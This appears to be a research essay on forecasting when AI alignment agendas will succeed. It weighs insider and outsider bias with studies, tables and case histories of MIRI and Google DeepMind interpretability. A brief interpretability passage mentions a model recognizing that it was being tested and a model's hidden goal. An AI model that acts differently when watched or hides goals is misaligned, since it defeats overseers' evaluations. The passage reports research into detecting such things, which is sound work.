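An invented example shows how much depends on these premises. Suppose an agenda will take 20 years. Insiders' estimates average 13 years, as in the five-agenda example, but have a standard deviation of only 3 years because insiders know the work well. Outsiders are right on average, but they know less, so their estimates have a standard deviation of 12 years. If we measure typical error as the square root of the average squared error, a single insider is off by 7.6 years and a single outsider by 12. A funder who can ask only one person would therefore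 do better to ask an insider.

With ten people in each group, the outsiders' random errors mostly average out, but the insiders' shared optimism doesn't.

| Outsiders' average error | Typical error, ten insiders | Typical error, ten outsiders | Typical error, all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 years | 3.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 5 years too late | 7.1 years | 6.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years too late | 7.1 years | 10.7 years | 2.5 years |
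| 5 years too early | 7.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |

Outsiders whose estimates are ten years too late are less accurate than insiders. Combining their estimates with the insiders' still cuts the insiders' typical error from 7.1 years to 2.5, because the two groups err in opposite directions. Adding outsiders who share the insiders' optimism helps only a little. The direction of the outsiders' error can therefore matter more than its size, but a funder can't observe either until the agenda finishes.

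### Whether people closer to the work are more optimistic

Some of the best evidence that outsiders are less optimistic than insiders comes from national technology forecasting surveys that use the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, analyzed a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998, in which experts rated their own knowledge. The more knowledge they claimed, the more optimistic they were. Among those with the highest self-ratings, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or government.

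Tichy attributed the experts' optimism to their involvement and to underestimating how hard it is to implement a technology and get people to adopt it. Self-selection could contribute too, but it should distort estimates most for poorly understood ideas, and Tichy found more optimism about the least pioneering innovations. A commercial stake might explain this, since businesses often have the most to gain from technologies that are close to market.

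He thought that self-rating was a sound way to choose experts, but that a panel should also include people with less specialized knowledge and different employers.

Studies of energy costs show that working closely with a technology can also make people more pessimistic about it. Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, combined three elicitations in which 67 American and European experts estimated the cost of building reactors in 2030. Industry experts expected costs 32% higher than comparable academics did, and experts in public institutions expected costs 14% higher.

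Anadón and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about labor, materials, licensing and permits, which academics rarely deal with. American experts expected reactors to cost 22% less than European experts did, perhaps because Europe had built reactors more recently and gone over budget.

An alignment agenda may have a similar divide. The researchers who invent a tool for inspecting AI models are insiders, while the engineers who would have to run it on a company's products may be outsiders. The engineers may know that the tool is too slow or raises too many false alarms. If success means that companies use the tool, the engineers' estimates could be later and more accurate than the inventors'.

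Solar power showed a different pattern. Anadon, Liu and colleagues, in *The impact of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions*, combined five elicitations with 66 experts. Private-sector experts were more optimistic than the others, but only their difference from public-sector experts was statistically significant, and that difference reversed when the analysis left out about a third of the estimates. Solar probably differed from nuclear because each industry's experts extrapolated from their own experience. Nuclear companies had recently seen delays and rising costs, whereas solar companies had seen prices fall quickly.

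The way researchers asked for estimates affected the answers more, and more consistently, than where the experts worked. Experts interviewed in person gave central estimates of solar costs roughly 50% to 70% lower than those who answered online. Similarly, in an experiment by Pezzo and colleagues, people predicted shorter times aloud than anonymously. The interview format may not explain the gap in solar estimates, because the in-person studies were also the ones that appeared in peer-reviewed journals. In the nuclear data, interviews made no significant difference to expected costs, though only 3% of the estimates came from interviews. Still, a funder who interviews insiders in person and sends outsiders an online form could mistake an effect of the format for a difference in opinion.

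### Being more optimistic than others is not the same as being wrong

Comparing groups of experts shows who is more optimistic, but not who is right. Suppose insiders say an agenda will take 12 years and outsiders say 20. If it takes 10 years, both groups were too pessimistic and the insiders were closer, but if it takes 25, both were too optimistic and the outsiders were closer. A funder who uses the outsiders' estimate instead of the insiders' is betting that the agenda will take more than 16 years, the midpoint of the two estimates.

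Wind power experts turned out to be too pessimistic about costs. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that costs fell much further in the five years after a 2015 survey than the surveyed experts had predicted. Experts surveyed in 2020 expected future costs to be 50% lower than the 2015 group had. Anyone who assumed the 2015 group was too optimistic and raised its cost forecasts would have made them less accurate.

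Testing whether insiders are biased requires comparing their forecasts with outcomes, as Brandes did for the UK's foresight programme. The clinical trials discussed earlier also allow this comparison, but they can't show whether outsiders would have forecast the results better.

These studies support a weaker premise than the argument needs. People close to a technology often disagree with people further from it, but the direction depends on what they have learned to expect from their work. The trial results and the logic of self-selection still suggest that alignment researchers' forecasts for their own agendas are too early. A funder should be less confident of this when an agenda's researchers have recently seen their own experiments fail.

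### How skeptics are selected

An outsider is anyone who has never worked on the agenda, and a skeptic is someone already known to doubt it. Funders who want a second opinion may turn to skeptics because their public criticism of the agenda makes them easy to find, but skeptics are a selected group too.

In the first version of the five-agenda example, estimates for every agenda average the correct 20 years, with a standard deviation of 6. Suppose the 10% of researchers with the longest estimates for one agenda become known as its skeptics. Their estimates average 30.5 years, while those of the researchers who join the agenda average 13.0. A funder who asks one person from each group and averages their answers gets 21.8 years on average, which is close to the truth only because two large errors nearly cancel.

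If only the most pessimistic 1% of researchers speak up, the skeptics' average rises to 36 years and the midpoint to 24.5. The midpoint therefore depends on how pessimistic someone has to be before the funder hears of them. An outsider chosen at random from the people who declined to join the agenda would estimate 21.7 years on average. Averaging the estimates of joiners and non-joiners, weighted by the size of each group as in the earlier section, gives exactly 20 years.

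Skeptics may have motives of their own. Many people qualified to criticize an alignment agenda work on another one and compete for the same grants and recruits. Someone who has repeatedly called an agenda hopeless will look foolish if it succeeds. Arguing against it in public may also strengthen their doubts, much as debaters came to believe in the side the organizers had assigned them.

A skeptic's estimate is also hard to combine with an insider's if both are dates, because the skeptic may think the agenda will probably never succeed, and "never" can't be averaged with "12 years". It is easier to combine their probabilities of success by a fixed date. If an insider gives a 60% chance of success by year 20 and a skeptic gives 10%, the simple average is 35%. A funder can then decide whether the two deserve equal weight.

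Skeptics' reasons are more useful than their effect on the average estimate. If a skeptic says a method works only on small models, the insiders can test it on a larger one. The objection may be sound even if the skeptic made it for selfish reasons. An outsider who picked a late date because research usually runs late gives the insiders nothing to test, although the date may be more accurate.

### The certainty trough

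Skeptics and insiders may also differ in how sure they are. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie rejected the idea that people become steadily more confident in a technology the closer they are to it. He had studied how the United States established the accuracy of its nuclear missiles. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post about that work, explains that people who produced the knowledge were often less sure of it than people who relied on it indirectly.

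The people most doubtful about the missiles were those alienated from them, such as supporters of bomber aircraft. One of them, Barry Goldwater, made the missiles' doubtful accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore starts fairly high for those closest to the work, dips for committed users (the trough) and rises again for opponents.

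In alignment, the people who run the experiments may know about unpublished failures. The leader who presents the results, the new recruit and the funder who has already backed the agenda may all be more confident that it works. If so, a funder who wants to hear doubts may not need to look outside the agenda. A researcher who recently tried to replicate a result may be more useful than the director or an outside critic.

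The trough, though, describes how certain people are, which is separate from how optimistic they are. Two researchers could both give 10 years as their even-odds date, while one thinks anything from 4 to 40 years is plausible and the other only 8 to 13. The first is less certain but no more pessimistic, and could still share the errors of self-selection, which shift the even-odds date itself.

Critics have also questioned the use of a single scale of distance. The blog post argues that Goldwater's doubts came from politics as well as distance, since people's views of the missiles depended on their branch of the military, their ambitions and their ideas about the Cold War. A rival alignment researcher's doubts could similarly reflect either a lack of information or a commitment to another approach, but the graph plots both as distance.

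Myanna Lahsen raised a more serious problem after interviewing and observing climate modelers and the atmospheric scientists who work with them. It was often hard to separate a model's producers from its users, because scientists at several sites built different parts. Modelers were also sometimes worse than some users at seeing their own models' flaws. So people who build something may have private knowledge of some of its flaws, but they can also be too attached to it, or too used to its assumptions, to notice others.

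The energy elicitations are ambiguous on this point. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) analyzed experts' cost estimates for five technologies, measuring uncertainty as the gap between an expert's high and low estimates, divided by the central one. Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of private-sector experts. This fits the trough if academics produce the knowledge and companies rely on it, but not if companies are the producers because they build the plants.

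Interviews made a larger difference, widening the ranges by 33% compared with mail or online surveys. An interviewer can ask what might go wrong and prompt an expert to consider more possibilities. A funder worried about overconfident insiders might therefore benefit more from careful interviews than from choosing different experts. But in the solar data, interviews also went with more optimistic central estimates, so interviewing might make the central date less realistic even while it improves the range.

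### Whether outsiders know enough

An outsider can be free of the insiders' bias but unable to tell a good agenda from a bad one. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) measured this trade-off in grant reviewing at the US National Institutes of Health, which relies on committees of working scientists. It found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

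*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an earlier draft, explains how Li separated bias from expertise. If reviewers are biased toward their own area, all applications in that area should benefit, regardless of quality. If reviewers are better informed about their area, strong applications should benefit and weak ones should suffer, because a reviewer close to the work can recognize a poor proposal.

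Li assembled data on almost 100,000 applications. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. The review committees had temporary members and permanent ones, who served four-year terms and had more influence. Because reviewers may cite good scientists more, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who were close to the same total number of reviewers but to different numbers of permanent members.

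She also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Many applicants had nearly finished the work before they applied and published it anyway, so she matched application titles to later papers and counted citations.

In the draft's results, each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But close reviewers were also better at picking out the strongest applications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports that excluding them would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, so their expertise helped slightly more than their bias hurt.

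Li's model also shows when biased advice stops being useful. Suppose a project's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a committee wants to fund projects above 60. A reviewer who knows the exact quality privately adds 10 points to projects in his own area, so he recommends any of them above 50. The committee knows about this bias and that the projects he recommends average 75, so it should still follow his advice, even though it will fund some projects between 50 and 60 that it would rather reject.

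If his bonus is 50 points, he recommends everything above 10. Those projects average only 55, so the committee does better to ignore him and fund nothing. A biased insider is better than no adviser only if his bonus is below 40 points. With a larger bonus, his recommendation contains too little information to act on, even though he still knows the exact quality of every project.

These results probably don't apply directly to estimates of time to success. The reviewers were judging other people's proposals in their own area, so most would count as outsiders to the project. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because researchers in a fashionable area cite each other whether or not the work succeeds. Still, Li's results suggest that funders should look for outsiders who work on something closely related, since people from unrelated areas may lack the knowledge that made the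 close reviewers useful.

However, reviewers whose expertise is close to a proposal's topic aren't always lenient. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals at a research university, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and also to highly novel ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) likewise cites a blinded experiment in which closer reviewers were harsher.

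The results may differ because specialists notice more flaws when they don't know whose work they are reading. The NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and had cited some of them, so they may have been favoring people they respected or an area they wanted to see funded. Specialists in the experiment had less opportunity to favor particular people. If this explanation is right, a funder could remove the names from a description of an agenda before sending it to specialists. It would be difficult to anonymize a well-known alignment agenda this way, because any specialist would know who leads it.

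Harsher scores also aren't necessarily more accurate. Boudreau and colleagues argue that their results, including the low scores for novel proposals, reflect the limits of how people evaluate new ideas. Many alignment agendas are unusual, so a panel of specialists in nearby areas might give late dates to every new approach, including those likely to succeed early.

### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress allow a more direct comparison between insiders and outsiders, because some of the outcomes are now known. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post from before the current AI boom, reported that an earlier analysis found little difference in accuracy between experts and non-experts.

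In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions over four months. Superforecasters are people who predicted events unusually accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports their median answers on AI. One question was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to declare that AGI existed. Another was when a single system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to tell it from a human.

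| Forecasters | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | One system passes all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 2046 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 2046 |

The AI experts were the most optimistic about fast progress, as one would expect from the selection argument, though only five of them answered the question about Bostrom and only nine answered the one about the tests. Someone who believed that argument in 2022 might have trusted the superforecasters instead, because they had better forecasting records and no careers in AI to protect.

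On at least one of the tournament's questions, adjusting the AI experts' estimate toward the superforecasters' would have made it less accurate. Participants predicted when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The median date was 2030 among the AI experts and 2035 among the superforecasters. AI companies announced gold-medal-level results in July 2025, so the AI experts' median was about five years too late and the superforecasters' about ten.

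The tournament also shows why agreement among outsiders can mislead. Participants worked in teams and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for the four-test system shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have converged because they learned each other's assumptions, which a funder could mistake for convergence on the right date.

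Their answers weren't very stable either. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. The two extra years can't plausibly explain the difference. Hadshar notes that there was little evidence that superforecasters' skill extended to technical subjects or to forecasts decades ahead.

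The Olympiad result is a reason not to automatically discount forecasts from people with a stake in the answer, but it is weaker evidence that such people are generally accurate. It concerns a single question, and other measures of AI progress rise for related reasons, so even several milestones reached earlier than expected would be closer to one large surprise than to many independent tests. People who always lean toward fast progress look accurate when progress is fast, but they would have looked equally wrong if AI had stalled.

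### Why AI capability is a poor guide to alignment agendas

Forecasts of AI capability also differ from forecasts of an alignment agenda's success because forecasters can extend long trends in computing power, spending and test scores. Few alignment agendas have similar trends, and a researcher who hasn't yet found the central idea can't predict by extrapolation when they will find it.

The leaders of AI companies can also help their forecasts come true by buying more chips or hiring more people, and they know their plans before outsiders do. The leader of a research agenda can hire too, but extra researchers may not help if the approach can't work.

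The most important difference is that AI as a whole can advance by many routes, while an agenda usually depends on one. Suppose ten independent approaches each have a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If insiders give their own approach a 50% chance, they overrate it by 30 percentage points, but someone who bets that at least one approach will succeed will probably win. A forecast that AI will advance soon can therefore be right even if most of the people building AI are too optimistic about their own methods.

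The same could be true of alignment. If one of 70 agendas solves the problem soon, the field's optimists will have been right, though most insiders may have been wrong about when their own agendas would succeed. A funder choosing among agendas needs to know about the individual forecasts, which the tournament didn't cover.

Fast AI progress can speed up alignment research, as with the AI systems that Chen and colleagues used to develop training methods, but it can also make the problem harder before the research is finished. An outsider who underestimates AI progress might therefore predict too late a date for an agenda's success, or overestimate its chance of succeeding in time.

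### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI's work on what MIRI called agent foundations, an alignment agenda about the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. Open Philanthropy found this work unusually hard to evaluate, so it sought opinions on MIRI's papers from its own technical advisers and from outside academics.

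Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations. In its published explanation of the grant, it concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its research agenda. It also thought the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might support. It called this view tentative, and some of its advisers thought versions of the research could have significant value if MIRI pursued them effectively.

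MIRI welcomed the grant but disagreed with the low opinion of its agenda and continued the work. The disagreement is hard to settle because it combines two questions. Academics can judge whether a theorem is new, correct and difficult. Judging whether it will help make a future AI system safe requires beliefs about what such a system will be like, which a mathematician or computer scientist from outside alignment may never have considered.

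MIRI's staff had thought about the agenda for years, but they had chosen it because they believed it mattered. Open Philanthropy's advisers knew more about alignment than a typical academic reviewer would. They were still a selected group, since people who work on machine learning may prefer agendas that use it. So the advisers could correct for MIRI's attachment to its own approach but might have brought an attachment to a different one.

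MIRI's next review was more favorable. In September 2016, the month of the grant announcement, MIRI published a paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety had reviewed the paper very positively.

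Open Philanthropy said that most of its advisers remained skeptical, but it had become more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. This is a sensible way to use a divided panel. If nine reviewers give an agenda a 1% chance of great success and the tenth gives it 30%, the average is 3.9%, nearly four times the majority's estimate. The funder's decision then depends mostly on whether the tenth reviewer knows something the others don't.

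A favorable review of one paper is weak evidence about when an agenda will succeed. The reviewers in 2016 and 2017 mainly judged the quality and promise of the research, and a brilliant result can leave most of an agenda unfinished. If Open Philanthropy had also published the probabilities that MIRI and each reviewer gave to agent foundations succeeding by 2026, it could now check whether the outsiders' forecasts were more accurate than MIRI's.

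## What people who have left an agenda can add

People who have left an agenda know, as insiders do, which experiments failed and which results the team never published. Like outsiders, they don't need the agenda to attract grants or recruits. But people's opinions of an agenda affect whether they stay, so those who leave can be as unrepresentative as current insiders.

### Who leaves and who stays

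Suppose an agenda will take 20 years and a laboratory assigns a large team to it at random. As in the five-agenda example, the team members' estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 6 years. The more pessimistic half then leaves. The average of either half of a normal distribution is about 0.8 standard deviations from the middle, so the stayers expect the agenda to take 15.2 years on average, and the leavers expect 24.8.

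The stayers' and leavers' estimates are each off by 4.8 years, in opposite directions, so averaging them gives the correct 20 years. A funder who switches from interviewing stayers to interviewing only leavers replaces one error with another of the same size.

The funder needs to weight the groups by size. If only the most pessimistic quarter leaves, the leavers' estimates average 27.6 years and the stayers' average 17.5. Interviewing equal numbers from each group gives an average of 22.5 years. To get the average of 20 across both groups, the funder needs to interview three stayers for every leaver.

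People who leave an agenda also chose to join it. In the five-agenda example, people who joined an agenda expected it to take 13.0 years on average, but it needed 20. If the more pessimistic half leave, and nobody's estimate has changed since joining, the leavers expect 16.2 years and the stayers 9.8. The leavers are more pessimistic than their former colleagues but still almost four years too optimistic. Averaging the two groups gives 13.0 years again, because it still leaves out the people who considered the agenda and turned it down.

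How to use leavers' estimates also depends on why they left. The table gives three reasons why half of a randomly assigned team might leave an agenda that needs 20 years. In the last row, a misleading early result convinced the whole team that the agenda would take 13 years, and the leavers were those who discovered the mistake.

| Why half the team left | Stayers' average | Leavers' average | Average of both |
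|---|---|---|---|
| They had the longest estimates | 15.2 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Pay, visas or burnout | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| They learned that a key result was wrong | 13.0 | 20.0 | 16.5 |

If the leavers learned something true, the funder should believe them and ignore the average. But the funder sees only that leavers are several years more pessimistic than stayers, which random errors could also produce. It helps to ask leavers what they expected when they joined and what changed their minds. Someone who raised their estimate from 13 years to 20 after an experiment failed can point to the experiment, and the funder can ask the stayers about it.

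People who leave an agenda because of pay or visas can help a funder detect strategic reporting. They didn't leave because of their opinion of the agenda, so they should be about as optimistic as the people who stayed, but they can speak more freely. They can't correct for self-selection, because they joined for the same reasons as everyone else. People who leave because of burnout are harder to classify, since slow progress can cause it.

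### Motives and memories

People who have left an agenda may also have a stake in whether it succeeds, since someone who gave up years of work on it has a reason to believe that leaving was right. Many of them, like many skeptics, work on a rival agenda. Others criticize something broader than their old agenda. For example, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made an argument about incentives that concerned when AI would arrive, not when MIRI's work would succeed.

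Some leavers judge the agenda too favorably instead. A researcher who has just resigned may need a reference from the agenda's leader, so it is safer to say she left over salary than to call the approach hopeless. A funder who asks again two years later may get a franker answer, but by then the researcher's knowledge is two years out of date, and she may have forgotten what she used to believe.

People's confidence in their memories may help the funder judge how accurate those memories are. In three experiments in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, participants recalled how generous they had been. Those whose recollections were further from the truth tended to be less confident in them, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.64. Remembering a forecast from years ago is a different task, and someone who has left an agenda could be confident but wrong. An old email or grant proposal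 containing the original estimate would be better evidence.

### How often researchers lose faith in their own work

A funder who relies on public statements will miss most of researchers' changes of mind, judging by *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which included an anonymous online survey of 316 scientists, many of them psychologists. Among the respondents, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether they had. Those who had lost confidence described the case for which they felt most responsible, and only 17% of these cases were a matter of public record.

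Respondents most often stayed silent because they didn't feel sure enough (68%). Other reasons were that the finding had attracted too little attention to need a correction (46%), that they didn't want to hurt their co-authors' feelings (33%) and that they worried about how people would see them (24%). If leavers behave similarly, those who publicly denounce an agenda are probably more certain than most. A funder who contacts leavers privately could hear from people with milder doubts.

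The project also invited psychologists to publish statements about findings they no longer trusted because of their own mistakes, and it received 13. About 12% of the survey's respondents, or roughly 38 people, had a case that would have qualified.

These statements show the value of inside knowledge. In seven of the 13, researchers admitted to flexible or selective analysis, such as trying several analyses and reporting the most favorable, which readers of the published papers probably could not have detected. Another researcher, Julia Strand, discovered that a timing error in her software had produced the effect she reported. But outsiders found some of the mistakes. One pair of researchers retracted a paper after a colleague, who wanted to use their public data in a workshop, questioned their statistical model. An agenda that publishes its data and failed experiments therefore relies less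 on people who leave to reveal its problems.

Rohrer and colleagues suggest that readers should take authors' loss of confidence in their own work seriously, because authors are normally biased in its favor. The same reasoning makes doubts from someone who has left an agenda more persuasive than a rival's, but it weakens once that person has joined a rival agenda.

The 44% figure can't be applied to alignment agendas. Rohrer and colleagues recruited through social media and scientists' mailing lists, including a group devoted to research methods, and they warn that their sample wasn't representative. Losing faith in one finding is also a much smaller step than leaving an agenda, and most respondents still worked at a university or research institute.

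### MIRI gives up on its main project

In December 2020, MIRI's research leaders announced that they were moving away from their main project, which they had started in 2017. This project was separate from the agent foundations work that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. They hoped to find a new basis for building AI that people could align, without relying on the training methods behind most modern systems. A year before the announcement, MIRI had felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

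In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI's then executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory itself. A funder would want to know, because another team might succeed if execution was the only problem.

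Soares gave no odds or date, but he said the work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. That is partly a judgment about when AGI will arrive. Suppose someone who left an agenda and someone who stayed both expect it to take 20 years, but the one who left expects AGI in 10 years and the other expects it in 25. The first will call the agenda hopeless and the second will call it promising, even though they agree on how long it will take.

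The announcement is credible partly because Soares and Yudkowsky were admitting that a project they had led was failing, and they had no replacement to promote. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) says only that the organization was looking for approaches with "better odds". MIRI also skipped its usual winter fundraiser while its plans were unclear. The admission was less risky, though, because MIRI had already received more than $6 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. Outsiders also couldn't check the verdict, since MIRI had kept the research private.

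Some staff stayed to try to rescue the project, and many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. MIRI gave no odds or date for the rescue either, and pointed out that working on it would take time away from looking for something better. Soares left even though he thought the agenda might still work, so a funder would have been wrong to treat his departure as a forecast of certain failure.

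MIRI's research leaders were already pessimistic about most other alignment proposals in 2020, and MIRI later grew less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would now put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast for AGI was 9 years away, which helps explain the urgency.

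This later verdict deserves a larger discount than the one in 2020, because by then MIRI had an alternative to promote, halting AI, and the case for that is stronger if technical research can't succeed in time. But Bourgon didn't oversell the alternative. He wrote that policy efforts were also very unlikely to work, but every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse.

One MIRI staff member dissented in the same document, arguing that the organization should keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people for experimental work. The dissenter thought stronger technical evidence could persuade regulators and AI companies to take the risks seriously. That is a reason to continue research, but it is compatible with Bourgon's view of how long alignment will take.

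### Google DeepMind turns away from full reverse engineering

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, gave reasons that outsiders can check more easily. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one. He no longer saw a realistic way to understand models well enough to guarantee that they weren't deceptive.

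Nanda also recalled thinking, when he entered the field four or five years earlier, that the ambitious version had a good chance of failing. If he remembers correctly, its failure is only weak evidence that he was overconfident. But he could have meant a 5% or a 25% chance of success, and his recollection can't replace an estimate written down at the time.

In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Much of their disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to make the features reproduce the model's activity more accurately. It was unclear how well this measure reflected the tools' usefulness.

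Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. When Anthropic's researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognizing that it was being tested, the best method was a simple adjustment to its internal activity, derived from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them across the field. They were useful, though, for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal.

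These researchers seem to have learned something true, as in the last row of the table, but mainly about one family of tools. Another route to full understanding might still work, and Nanda and colleagues wrote that they couldn't rule out success with more time and investment. They said near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach, but gave no date or probability. They wanted their work to be useful within about ten years, and especially within two to five, because AGI might come that soon. A researcher who thought full understanding had a good chance of arriving in 25 years could also have left the agenda for that reason.

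They also recommended a new approach and called on others to join them. They said that Google hadn't pressured them to prove themselves useful, and that their strongest reason for the change was how promising the new approach looked. People can leave an agenda for this reason even if their estimate of it hasn't changed. If someone gives an agenda a 20% chance of success and then finds another with a 40% chance, their move to the second gives no new information about the first.

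A longtime critic of this kind of interpretability thanked Nanda for writing the explanation and said that "most people pivot quietly". Another reader said he had made a similar move almost a year earlier. These departures are not independent evidence, because the people involved influence one another. Nanda and colleagues credited several outside researchers with reaching the same conclusions first. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic commented on their draft, and his team later shifted its priorities in a similar direction.

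### What the stayers replied

Four days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) that reports of the agenda's death "have been greatly exaggerated". He pointed to progress in finding circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behavior. In 2022, researchers had explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Those heads had more than 1,500 channels in total. By 2025, Gao's team could explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

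Someone who left the agenda in 2022 wouldn't know about this progress, which shows how quickly a leaver's knowledge can become outdated. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Gao's team trained new models designed to be easier to understand, while the 2022 researchers worked on an existing one. Gao guessed that his team could extend its methods to existing models.

Gao acknowledged that every existing interpretability technique scored zero on the strictest tests researchers could think of, so they had to measure progress with weaker ones. He conceded that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible, and he didn't give a date for it either, but he thought the payoff was large enough to justify trying.

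Gao and Nanda disagreed less about the agenda's prospects than their titles suggest. Both thought it might fail and considered it one bet among several. They differed mainly over whether more researchers should make that bet. They had also discussed the question before publishing, since Nanda commented on Gao's draft.

Other supporters were more specific about time. One of Gao's readers proposed calling an interpretability agenda promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Research that looks very limited today could meet that standard. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, expresses confidence that researchers can build the tools to understand and design AI systems before superintelligent models are in wide use. That deadline depends on when superintelligence arrives, and Goodfire has a commercial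 reason to be hopeful because it sells interpretability.

One reader argued that judging research by whether it will pay off within ten years discourages the most important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would lead to. Another, replying to Gao, doubted that full understanding was a coherent goal, because AI models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. This reader added that a weaker goal might be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach.

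Gao named an intermediate goal that both sides could forecast. He thought researchers could produce an understandable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, if they had better measures of interpretability. If Gao and Nanda each gave a probability that this would happen by 2030, a funder could compare a stayer's forecast with a leaver's and later see whose was closer.

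## How an elicitation could measure the bias

Forecasts from Gao and Nanda would only allow a comparison between one researcher who stayed with an agenda and one who left. To measure the bias across a field, a funder could survey researchers and ask each of them to estimate when every agenda on a list, including their own, will succeed. The funder would need to define success for each agenda and ask everyone in the same format, because changing the definition or interviewing people can shift their answers by years.

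Each estimate then has four parts:

estimate = agenda effect + rater effect + own-agenda gap + noise

The agenda effect is how long researchers in general think the agenda will take. The rater effect is how much longer or shorter one person's estimates are than other people's, whatever the agenda. The own-agenda gap applies only when researchers rate the agenda they work on, and noise is the variation these three terms don't explain.

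### A three-by-three example

Suppose that researchers a, b and c each work on the agenda with the same letter and give these estimates in years.

| Rater | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 (own) | 15 | 20 |
| b | 14 | 13 (own) | 24 |
| c | 9 | 14 | 13 (own) |

The three own ratings average 10 years and the other six average 16, so the own-agenda gap is −6 years. Subtracting the averages works here because each researcher and each agenda appears once among the own ratings and twice among the others, so differences in researchers' general optimism and differences between the agendas cancel out.

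Looking at one agenda at a time would be misleading because researcher b gives long estimates for every agenda. For agenda B, b estimates 13 years and the other two researchers' estimates average 14.5, so b seems almost unbiased, while c seems nine years too hopeful about C. After adjusting for how long each researcher's estimates generally are, all three have the same gap of −6 years.

Adding six years to each researcher's rating of their own agenda and averaging again gives 11 years for A, 16 for B and 21 for C. A funder who had asked only insiders would have heard 4, 13 and 13 years and concluded that B and C were equally fast.

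Subtracting the averages is unreliable if people skip agendas. If b declines to rate C, the average for other people's agendas falls to 14.4 years because the missing rating was the longest, and the gap appears to be only −4.4. A regression that estimates all the effects together still recovers −6 from the remaining eight ratings.

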